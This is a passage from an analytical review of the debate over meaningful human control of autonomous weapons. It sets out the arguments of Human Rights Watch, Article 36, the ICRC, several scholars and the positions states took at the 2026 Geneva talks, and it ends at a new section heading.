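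Part of the case concerns distinction. Telling whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender may depend on reading tone of voice or body language, which Human Rights Watch argues people can usually do because they identify with other people. Proportionality is judged by what a reasonable commander would do, and there is no formula for comparing a destroyed bridge with the deaths of four civilians. The organization doubts that a machine could do this, however much data it had on past attacks, because the comparison requires a person to apply general principles and experience to a new situation. It quotes the Holy See, which told the Geneva meetings that such judgment "cannot be put into algorithms".

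The claim about distinction depends on what machines can do, and AI models interpret speech and images much better now than they did in 2016. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a robot without fear or anger might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers. If he proved right, this part of the case for human control would lose most of its force, at least in situations where engineers had tested the robot.

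Article 36 tried to avoid the problem with an argument that does not depend on technology. Its 2013 paper objected to the British ministry describing proportionality as "difficult for a machine to solve", because the phrase implies that a solution exists. Commanders and lawyers disagree about how to strike the balance, and the law develops through their disagreements. The law also draws authority from people who obey it when they could do otherwise. Nobody would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the law, so a machine's compliance could never have the same significance. This is a serious point about how law works, although a civilian might reasonably care more about being spared than about whether the attacker chose to spare them.

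Human Rights Watch also appeals to the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases no treaty covers by referring to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The group argues that the clause is relevant to weapons outside human control because no existing treaty deals specifically with them. Lawyers can debate how much a principle of humanity prohibits by itself, and the campaign's demand for a treaty suggests it does not want to rely on the clause alone.

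The treaties on mines offer better support. In 1907 states agreed not to lay unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines became harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that their victims set off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Treaty members may therefore use a Claymore mine, which sprays fragments in one direction, if a soldier watches and fires it, but not if it is attached to a tripwire. The device is the same in both cases, so the legal difference must lie in the human role. The parallel with autonomous weapons is not exact, because mines go on killing for decades after a war, and this did much to turn public opinion against them.

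The campaign's concerns also extend to policing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that governments will use autonomous weapons in law enforcement, where human rights law applies and the rules on force are stricter than in battle. The African Union's human rights commission declared in 2015 that officers must personally control the release of force when they use advanced technology. Privacy International (2026), which campaigns on surveillance and data protection, complains that the debate often focuses too narrowly on armed conflict. Neither a Pentagon weapons directive nor a treaty limited to war covers other governments' use of these weapons in policing.

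### Who answers for an unlawful death

Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap". A weapon cannot commit a crime because it has no intentions, and punishing it would deter nothing. Human Rights Watch also sees obstacles to convicting the commander instead. A commander who did not choose the target and could not foresee the strike lacks the intent or knowledge that most war crimes require. The law also holds commanders responsible if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a commander may be unable to prevent what an autonomous weapon does and cannot punish it.

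According to the 2016 memorandum, requiring meaningful control would close the gap in two ways. The commander would make the decisions that lead to a strike, so a court could hold them directly liable for an unlawful one. The law could also make it a crime to use a weapon without such control, regardless of what it hit, so prosecutors could charge a reckless commander even if nobody died.

Roff and Moyes see the responsibility gap partly as a confusion. If lawyers treat the weapon as a tool, whoever uses it is responsible for using it properly. The gap opens only when lawyers treat the machine as an agent that makes its own decisions. But calling something a tool does not make it controllable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.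 If a government simply declares a commander responsible when these are missing, the result may be unfair to the commander and difficult to enforce in court.

Existing weapons can also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime, for example when a guided missile malfunctions after a careful launch. The argument is therefore strongest if autonomous weapons make such cases much more common. It is weaker against a single, well-tested weapon that a commander uses in a small area.

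### The objection from dignity

Human Rights Watch also has a moral objection that does not depend on the legal ones. It argues that a decision to kill requires some understanding of what a life is worth and what its loss means. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile lacks the understanding a person has, and it cannot feel the weight of the decision or hold back out of empathy, as a person might. It treats a human being as a set of data points, which many campaigners call "digital dehumanisation". Human Rights Watch thinks that such a killing would violate the victim's dignity even if the victim were a soldier whom the law allows the enemy to kill.

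The 2025 report states that weapons that made no errors would still offend dignity, according to a passage quoted by Common Dreams, and would therefore still need prohibitions and regulations. This separates the objection from most of the others, because no test result could answer it, whereas engineers can try to answer a complaint about mistaken identity with a better sensor.

Critics can reply that few deaths in war are dignified. An artillery crew that shells a trench from twenty kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals in it and feels little about them. A supporter of the dignity argument might answer that the crew, or its commander, at least decided to attack those people in that place, whereas no one makes this decision when a weapon selects its own targets. That difference is real, but it may matter little to the people in the trench. Also, if an autonomous weapon killed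 fewer civilians than the available alternative, anyone who rejected it on grounds of dignity would have to explain why dignity matters more than those lives.

The dignity argument applies most clearly to weapons that target people and hardly at all to a gun that shoots down rockets, so it supports a narrower ban than the phrase "killer robots" might suggest. Human Rights Watch's recent proposals reflect this. In a statement to the Geneva talks ahead of the November 2026 Review Conference, it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a separate ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The ICRC also supports the first ban, as one of several specific limits.

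### Three attempts at a test

An engineer could not work out from any of these arguments how much control is enough. Several scholars have tried to specify this, and their answers differ depending on whether they started from current military practice, the philosophy of responsibility, or the reasons for wanting control.

Horowitz and Scharre, who each had a part in the American directive at different times, began with military practice. Without a clear definition, they warned in 2015, the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that seemed to resolve the issue. They compared campaigners' statements with the ways in which soldiers, pilots and naval crews already use weapons, and found three components:

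1. People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

The button-presser fails the first component. An officer who fires at a building with no idea who is inside fails the second, even if the decision is conscious. An army fails the third if it gives a complicated system to people who do not know its limitations. Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show why that matters. American Patriot air defense systems mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite these accidents in connection with the accountability gap.

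Horowitz and Scharre rejected a much stricter test proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers. It required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly stopping the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that armies have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be stopped after release. Most accepted weapons fail the test, so it does little to identify what is new about autonomous ones. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that fired automatically under human supervision, and these had raised few objections in decades of use.

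This is a fair criticism of the stricter test, but whatever armies already do would probably pass a standard derived from current practice. Roff and Moyes leave open how far existing practice should determine future expectations. The three components are also so close to the American directive that a government could accept them and change very little. Even so, Horowitz and Scharre's think tank, CNAS, did not endorse the phrase. It told the Geneva delegates that its findings did not settle whether the concept was useful or necessary (CNAS 2015).

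Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, drew on theories of free will. They adapted an account by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the way its users decide and act, and derive one condition for control from each condition for responsibility.

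One condition, which they call tracking, requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander does not want to attack if children are near the target. The system must correctly detect whether children are there and change its behavior accordingly. It must do this reliably across different situations, so one correct result proves little. The philosophers give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but researchers discovered that it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A weapon that recognized enemy lorries by the desert behind them would fail the tracking condition for the same reason, even if it had never hit the wrong lorry.

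The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of poor training. Nobody is then in a position to prevent an accident, even though everyone has followed the rules.

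Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so the philosophers disagree with Asaro, who thinks someone must make a decision close to the time of every attack. They are closer to the American position that people can exercise judgment in planning. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a general may not be able to assess a weapon's accuracy, its software, its vulnerability to tampering and the conditions of a particular battlefield all at once. They also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if left to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

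A commander who knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, satisfies both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for control. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and it is clear whom to prosecute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable conduct. A treaty that required only this kind of control would therefore still need the ordinary law of war alongside it. They also acknowledge that people who agree on the tracking condition can still dispute whether a weapon meets it, because they disagree about whose reasons the weapon should follow.

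In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini complained that the requirement was still "little more than an empty box". They tried to define it by asking what human control is for. Their answer was that a person should be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, should be legally accountable if the weapon breaks the rules, and should be the one who makes decisions about people's lives. They thought earlier proposals were wrong to prescribe one form of control for every weapon. The Dutch government, for example, considered control at the planning stage sufficient. They found this too permissive for a weapon that searches for targets after launch, because the situation may change while nobody can influence what the weapon does. They also thought that requiring strict control of every weapon would needlessly restrict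 defenses against rockets.

They adapted a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and assigned different levels of control to different uses.

| Level | What the person and the program do | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the targets and starts every attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
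| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | Targets that people chose during planning; attacks on people or occupied objects in structured settings without civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it | Purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down rockets |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | No exception proposed |

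Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. The exceptions are if-then rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that learns, moves in a swarm or waits in the air for targets is harder to predict, which is a reason to require the higher levels of control. A weapon fails the test when its users exercise less control than the rules require for that use. With supervision alone, a missile defense battery would pass, but a drone that circles for hours and attacks vehicles would fail.

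A person can also be at the right level on the scale and still contribute nothing, as the button-presser does. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want operators to be trained against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, and want systems to be able to explain to them why they recommend a target. They admit that such explanations are difficult to achieve in weapons that use machine learning.

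Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme is the easiest of the three to apply, because an inspector can more easily check whether an operator has to approve targets than whether a weapon tracks moral reasons. It also answers the American complaint that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. The Pentagon's directive already makes similar distinctions when it exempts supervised defenses from senior review. But the Pentagon grants its own exceptions, including for weapons at level 5, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would have governments negotiate them. In a forum that works by consensus, one government could block an exception that everyone else considered reasonable, which would make the strict default hard for military powers to accept.

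Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a shorter test that assesses time, geography and "discernment". Someone still has to decide how much time and how large an area are compatible with control.

### Is the phrase empty?

Article 36 has never claimed that the phrase settles these questions. It called the concept a "space for discussion and negotiation" in 2016 and, in a 2017 paper, a "placeholder" for the recognition that some human control is necessary and that its limits need further work. It also argued that critics who fixate on the adjective miss the point, because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states decided what the control consists of.

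Even if the adjectives are interchangeable, the group prefers "meaningful" because it expresses a general principle and leaves room for concerns about dignity. It finds "appropriate" too dependent on context and thinks "sufficient" suggests a bare minimum. The group did not want these differences of emphasis to hold up the more important work on the elements of control. Human Rights Watch takes a similar view. In its statement ahead of the 2026 conference, it was willing to accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an alternative, since "the characterization is more important than the specific term".

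UNIDIR added in 2014 that the law of war also leaves "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" undefined. The comparison is only partly helpful, because military manuals, court decisions and later treaties on particular weapons have given those older terms some content, while governments that endorse human control today may have quite different weapons in mind. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof regards this lack of agreement as the trade-off for the broad support behind "meaningful human control".

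The reply that the phrase opens a negotiation convincingly explains what Article 36 was trying to do in 2013. Diplomats who could not agree on a definition of autonomy could at least discuss what people should continue to do. But negotiators can also remove content. Human Rights Watch complained in the same statement that the Geneva draft no longer required the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Predictability and reliability had been the first of Article 36's elements, and Human Rights Watch argued that without them a text could mention human control without making it meaningful.

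## The Red Cross position: control over effects, and limits on weapons

Predictability is also central to the position of the ICRC, which has urged states since 2015 to limit autonomous weapons, and since 2021 to do so by treaty. The campaign regards the ICRC as an ally. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the 2021 position as a significant development, both for its demand for new law and for the structure of its proposed rules. One of those rules was a ban on weapons that target people, a ban that Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) had already advocated.

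Article 36 and the ICRC still favor different standards. Article 36 (2024) wants a treaty whose prohibitions and obligations together ensure "meaningful human control". The ICRC wants people to control a weapon's effects on its surroundings, and thinks a treaty could achieve this without explicitly requiring "human control".

### Control over effects

The ICRC bases its argument on existing law. To avoid an indiscriminate attack, an attacker must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Proportionality depends on the civilian harm the attacker expects and the military advantage they anticipate. An attacker can do none of this with a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* concludes that IHL requires human control over a weapon's effects "in the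 circumstances of a specific attack". The law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon at every stage, so it does not prohibit all autonomous weapons.

Suppose a warship far from any shipping lane switches its defensive gun to automatic. The crew cannot approve each burst, but they control the gun's effects because they know that anything small and fast approaching the ship is almost certainly a missile, and that stray shells will fall into empty water. An operator who can recall a drone at any moment still lacks control over its effects if they do not know that its sensors confuse ambulances with troop carriers.

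The ICRC told the Geneva group in September 2026 that requiring human control over a weapon's effects was not a new standard, because it followed from existing rules. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, Switzerland, Ireland and France had made the same point that morning. Military powers should find this requirement easier to accept than a demand for constant control, and it leaves room for the American view that people can exercise judgment before launch.

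The ICRC treats each selection and engagement as a separate attack, so a commander must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. Article 36 would accept that a weapon hitting six vehicles in one field is carrying out a single attack. The ICRC's December 2025 position paper makes one allowance. If several strikes serve to destroy one composite objective, such as an air-defense network with many radars, the commander may assess the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation. Unrelated strikes must each be proportionate on their own.

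Requiring control over a weapon's effects can also mean requiring control over the weapon itself. Some weapons attack too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon is available that would let a person stop the strike and spare civilians, the duty to take precautions may require the commander to use it. In the ICRC's view, an attacker cannot choose an autonomous weapon and then cite its speed to justify taking fewer precautions.

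### The 2020 study behind the limits

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which researches arms control, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what such control involves in practice. They drew on a two-day workshop in June 2019, whose participants included Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Peter Asaro.

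They identified three difficulties in applying IHL to these weapons. The "numbers" challenge is that the law requires evaluations that nobody can reduce to the numerical measurements a weapon works with. The "context" challenge is that a commander's assumptions about the target and its surroundings may no longer hold when the weapon strikes. The third challenge is predictability, because even a program with fixed rules can have different consequences in different places, and a weapon that keeps learning after launch may change its rules.

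Some of the experts thought better technology might eventually overcome these difficulties. Others thought IHL limits autonomy however sophisticated the weapon becomes. They nevertheless agreed on a minimum of three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its tasks, the time and area in which it operates, and its effects, and provide for deactivation.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from it, for example with fences, warnings or exclusion zones.
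- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

This agreement is useful because it doesn't depend on who is right about future technology, whereas Human Rights Watch's argument about distinction partly does.

When one kind of control is weak, the others must be stronger, much as Article 36's requirements can offset one another. Boulanin and colleagues thought that most foreseeable uses would need all three kinds, and that the three together must give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. They doubted that states could usefully write detailed technical criteria for human control, and expected limits on particular types of weapon and on the circumstances of their use to work better. They left open whether these limits should be law.

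### The recommendations of 2021

The ICRC had left the same question open until 12 May 2021, when it called for binding rules. The ICRC (2021) recommended that states:

1. prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
2. prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
3. regulate the rest by limiting their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which armies use them, and by requiring effective human supervision and timely intervention.

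Under the two-tier approach, states would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. In an August 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) presents this approach as the way to keep human control and judgment over the use of force.

Under the first recommendation, *understanding* a weapon requires users to know how its sensors work and what matches its target profile. *Predicting* its effects requires them to foresee with reasonable certainty what it will do in the conditions they face, including bad weather and enemy attempts to deceive it. *Explaining* a strike requires them to say why the weapon hit one object and not another, since otherwise a court could not hold anyone to account. The ban covers weapons that are opaque by design, as well as more transparent ones used in circumstances the user cannot assess. The ICRC is most concerned about machine learning, especially if it can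 change what a weapon attacks after launch. It thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

The ICRC admits that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so the scope of its proposed ban depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Scharre told Defense One (2021) that if the proposals gained support, governments would argue about what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon. For example, engineers might show in thousands of trials that an image-recognition program almost never mistakes a bus for a tank, yet be unable to say how it tells them apart. Its users could then predict its effects fairly well without being able to explain them. Since the recommendation requires that effects be sufficiently understood and explained as well as predicted, the weapon might be banned despite an excellent record.

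The ICRC's wording has since become firmer. In 2021 it gave the absence of civilians as one example of a limit on where armies might use these weapons. In 2024 it proposed avoiding "concentrations of civilians". The December 2025 paper would confine the weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes the weapon if effective supervision and timely deactivation are not feasible.

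### The ban on targeting people

In August 2026 the ICRC told the Geneva group that the chair's latest draft was a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but asked for two additions. One would prohibit the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" echoes the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines.

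A person's legal protection from attack depends on conduct and intention, which a target profile captures badly. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for his own profit, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating in the fighting and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases.

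Surrender is also hard to recognize. Some states understand a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Wounded soldiers are protected too, and a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. An army that released a swarm that could recognize neither surrender nor injury might violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

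An autonomous gun might pose no danger to civilians in a fenced border zone they never enter, but these examples help to show that it could still fire on enemy soldiers who have surrendered or collapsed. The case for allowing such a gun would be stronger if engineers could make it recognize surrender and injury reliably, although the ICRC, like Human Rights Watch, also objects on grounds of dignity.

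The August paper raises the same concern about policing as Human Rights Watch and adds that criminals or terrorists might acquire such weapons. The ICRC also wants to act early. In 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from mines. But remotely controlled guns at some borders could already select human targets by themselves, leaving only the decision to fire to an operator. Companies had also offered versions that did not need an operator.

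The ban would not protect everyone whom an autonomous weapon might kill. A weapon that recognizes tanks could still attack one with four people inside, because its target profile represents the vehicle rather than the people in it. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considers them most acute when people are the target. This distinction is workable, though the moral difference may be small when a targeted vehicle has people inside.

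### The restriction to military objectives by nature

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", a limit that earlier Geneva drafts had included. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective in four ways. A tank, a warship or a military radar is one by its *nature*. A hill may become one because of its *location*, a hotel because of its *use* to house troops, and a bridge because of its *purpose*, if enemy forces are about to cross it.

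Objects in the last three groups can lose their military value while a weapon is still searching. The troops may leave the hotel, or the enemy may choose another bridge. A warship will normally still be a military objective when the weapon finds it, and it is also easier to recognize. The ICRC points out that a weapon searching for the sonar signature and shape of a particular type of submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

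This restriction would allow only objects as targets, so it overlaps with the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. But the restriction applies only to use, while the ban would also stop a government from developing a weapon to target people. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the restriction in an earlier draft as an attempt to address antipersonnel weapons, but still urged states to make the rules on those weapons explicit.

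### What separate limits make easier to check

A government that promises meaningful control, or appropriate judgment, can always claim to have provided it. The ICRC's limits are more specific. A reviewer can check whether any of a weapon's target profiles represents a person or a civilian type of truck. Engineers can test whether the weapon stops after the permitted number of strikes and whether the deactivation command works. If a drone attacks a hotel, the attack violates the restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature, regardless of how carefully the commander thought beforehand.

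Separate limits also let governments disagree about one point without reopening the others. Civilian engineers already use similar limits. The ICRC (2019) noted that safety standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set requirements for supervision, predictability and operating conditions.

Some limits are much less exact than others. The ICRC stressed in September 2026 that the measures in the Geneva draft set no maximum area or duration, so two armies could adopt very different limits and both claim to comply. Checking compliance also depends on access, because an outsider might not notice a software upgrade or even a change of doctrine that, the ICRC warns, could turn some remotely controlled weapons into autonomous ones. The ICRC does not want disagreement over verification to delay a treaty, and points out that many weapons treaties have no verification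 system. A government's own reviewers and lawyers would therefore usually be the first to apply the limits.

### Are the limits too rigid?

Several governments want to decide for themselves which measures a situation requires. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the United States as unwilling to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain operations. In the September session, Canada argued that the measures in the draft should depend on context and that states need not apply all of them. Singapore objected to an Irish proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defense crew may have only seconds to respond.

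The ICRC's position largely avoids Singapore's objection, because it requires the ability to supervise and intervene only as far as feasible. In response to Canada, the ICRC argued that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, although the details will vary. It also argued that the measures set no thresholds and reflect what armies already do. This argument makes the draft's measures look fairly undemanding, but it also gives up some of the precision that separate limits were supposed to bring.

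The two additions and the rule about civilians are harder to defend as flexible. They would forbid some attacks that existing law allows, such as an autonomous strike on an empty bridge that an enemy column is approaching. Taken literally, the December 2025 paper would also forbid a tank from using its automatic defense against incoming rockets in a town where civilians remain. The looser 2024 wording might forbid this too, since a town is a concentration of civilians.

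The ICRC replies that states have also restricted weapons with some lawful uses when they judged that the military benefit did not justify the risks. An army could still attack the bridge with a weapon that an operator aims, and the ICRC would let states exempt a weapon with an autonomous mode from the restrictions while a person selects its targets. This is a good answer for the bridge, but it does little for the tank crew, who may not have time to aim at a rocket.

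Another objection is that limits on autonomy could increase civilian deaths by keeping armies from using more accurate weapons. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argues that automating target selection and engagement can help a munition home in on targets that an operator has selected. The ICRC maintains that autonomous weapons are *less* precise, because their users know less about what the weapons will hit. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the ICRC does not count a missile as autonomous if it locks on to a target its operator has already chosen, and its limits would not apply to it.

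The ICRC says the claim that machines might obey the law better than soldiers makes the wrong comparison. It argues that people use both autonomous weapons and other weapons, so the relevant question is whether people cause less harm when they choose each target or when they leave the choice to a weapon. This framing is better, but it doesn't settle the issue. The ICRC infers from how autonomous weapons work that they make it harder to comply with the law, and evidence from actual use could support or weaken that inference.

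### Does existing law already cover them?

In a 2025 submission to the UN, the United States argued that the law of war "already provides the applicable framework" for weapons that use AI. The ICRC partly agrees. It says its recommendations rest on existing principles and that a rigorous national review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the same limits. If existing law already requires control over effects, as the ICRC insists, a government may reasonably ask what a treaty would add.

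The ICRC argues that governments disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and that a treaty would give commanders and engineers a common interpretation. National reviews, which the advocacy group Article 36 also distrusts, cannot provide one, and reviewers will struggle to assess a weapon if they do not understand how it works.

The ICRC also wants some rules that go beyond existing law. It asked for the two additions in August 2026 partly so that the Geneva text would not "merely restate" IHL. A government can therefore accept control over effects as an existing obligation and still reject a ban on targeting people or a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

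## The case that existing law needs no separate standard of human control

Some governments oppose both new limits on targets and any separate legal requirement of human control, whether in the American wording or the campaign's, because they think the law of war already requires whatever human involvement an attack needs. Israel, Russia, India, Turkey, Australia, Czechia and the United States each took a version of this position in Geneva in September 2026, though the United States keeps its own flexible standard as internal policy. These governments disagree about how much existing law requires.

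### The argument step by step

The law of war regulates what attackers may target, how much civilian harm they may expect to cause and how much care they must take. It generally does not prescribe how they reach a decision or which tasks they may leave to a machine. A gunner may find a tank with binoculars, by radar or because a computer has classified a heat image, and the same rules apply each time. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting on 1 September, Czechia's delegate told the Geneva group that the decisive question was therefore whether people could use a weapon lawfully in the circumstances they anticipated, rather than whether it had autonomous functions.

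No general treaty on the conduct of war lists human control among an attacker's duties. The treaties on mines come closest, but they cover particular weapons, and a defender of existing law can argue that states wrote them because no general duty existed. States can also make law by custom, but Turkey's delegate reminded the group that this takes consistent practice and a belief among states that the law obliges them to follow it. Turkey fully supports human control as a policy but thinks practice is still too unsettled to have produced a rule.

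Attackers must also take every feasible precaution, which includes choosing the means likely to cause the least civilian harm. If an autonomous function is the most reliable way to hit the right target, an attacker may rely on it, and may sometimes have a legal reason to prefer it. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which its operator can no longer abort the attack. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, the delegate added that an autonomous weapon might still abort by itself. For example, a missile's software might recognize a bus that pulls up beside the target three seconds before impact, too late for an operator to react. A rule requiring human control during those three seconds might deprive the passengers of their best protection.

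On this view, human involvement is a way to comply with the law, not a duty in itself. The existing rules already require it wherever an attack would be unlawful without it. A separate rule would therefore add only a ban on attacks that are otherwise lawful, in which the attacker chose a military target, expected no excessive civilian harm and took every feasible precaution. Supporters of a separate rule can reply that laws often prohibit risky conduct before it causes harm, as a speed limit does on an empty road. That is a sensible reason to create a rule, but it does not show that the law of war already contains one.

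*Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, made much the same case in the mid-2010s. Before using any weapon, commanders consider the likely presence of civilians, the expected military advantage and the weapon's limitations. The article concludes that, because commanders already exercise human judgment in this way, meaningful human control need not be a separate principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Yet it recommends that Australia adopt the phrase in its national policy and presents a treaty as a way to give all armies "a level playing field".

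### Israel's objection to a single concept

Israel gave the fullest version of the argument that afternoon. Its delegate objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because, as a single concept, it might suggest "a form of ongoing human control over the operation of the system". The delegate admitted that other readings were possible, but thought that joining the two terms "strongly invites" this one. Like the United States, Israel holds that people can exercise judgment beforehand, when they design the weapon and plan the mission, without supervising the whole operation.

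The worry is practical. Suppose an army sends a weapon through heavy jamming to search empty desert for radars. If a treaty required human judgment and control without further detail, an opponent could claim that the army broke it as soon as the radio link failed. A sentence saying that the treaty does not require constant direct control would largely answer this complaint, and Ireland, Norway and Pakistan, which all wanted strong wording, were willing to include one.

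Israel had other objections that such a sentence would not resolve. It opposed a clause under which people would have to determine, from an attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL. The clause could be read as requiring a human determination for each use, which Israel said the law does not demand. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome and leave open how decisions are made. In its view, judgment and control are "not themselves a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of supporting compliance. Israel also opposed requiring a person to authorize substantial changes to a weapon's mission, since software might lawfully make them within limits that people had set beforehand.

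The American position is close to this but concedes more. The United States called control and human judgment components of compliance but said they should not become legal rules or standards. It also denied that the law requires a specific finding that an attack will be lawful. But it considers three measures always necessary under the existing rules: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. Feasibility affects only how thorough these measures must be. On the American account, a commander who released a weapon without assessing its effects would therefore have broken the law even if the weapon hit nobody.

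### Russia's reasons and India's

Russia told the group that people must exercise judgment and control over autonomous weapons, but that each state decides how. Russia (2026) gave its reasons in a June working paper on military AI. It argues that the law already contains a broad range of restrictions, and that new ones would be premature until states agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI. It thinks standards for "responsible" use would leave one group of countries free to act while holding back technology in "undesirable" ones. It also calls reliability, explainability and traceability subjective and "non-legal in nature".

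Russia would accept methods of human control that include limits on targets, time and area, as well as testing, operator training and deactivation. It would also accept quality control during production and supervision of how parts are scrapped. The last two may be useful, but quality control during production does not help a commander foresee what a weapon will hit. Russia also does not say which methods, if any, a state must use.

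In September Russia also objected to making the anticipated effects of an attack a basic criterion. Its delegate asked who would decide whether a state had forecast them correctly. The question is awkward for Russia, which considers existing law sufficient, because the proportionality rule in that law already depends on the harm an attacker expects.

*No New Rules Needed* (Gerald Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) compares Russia's arguments with its conduct in Ukraine. Some Russian drones trail a fiber-optic cable, which lets an operator steer them or abort an attack despite jamming. Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. By Mako's figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. He concludes that Russia's systems are likely to weaken compliance without international governance and standards of meaningful human control. The evidence is a good reason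 to distrust a government's own account of its safeguards, but it is a poor argument for a control standard. The operators of cable-guided drones already had about as much control as a standard could require, and they still carried out attacks that existing law forbids.

India's reasons are more practical. It told the Geneva group that it was comfortable saying that compliance with IHL requires control and human judgment. It thought the draft's specific measures could support compliance but were not necessary in themselves, so a state might adopt only one or two of them. For example, India doubted that an operator could always deactivate a weapon in time, since that depends on the weapon's design, and suggested that redirecting it might sometimes work instead. It also wanted the text to recognize that people make these judgments in good faith, based on the information they have at the time.

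Pradhan (2025), in *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, connects India's preference for flexible, voluntary commitments with its pragmatism about technology, its "unique security considerations" and its commitment to IHL. India's votes in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee suggest a government open to persuasion. India abstained on one resolution about autonomous weapons on the grounds that the Geneva group was already addressing the full range of concerns (India, 2024). It voted for the next one and thanked the sponsors for accommodating India's concerns (India, 2025). Russia, by contrast, voted against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). Both governments wanted the subject to stay with the CCW, whose members extended the talks for two more years in November 2026 (ABC News,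 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### Software as a form of human control

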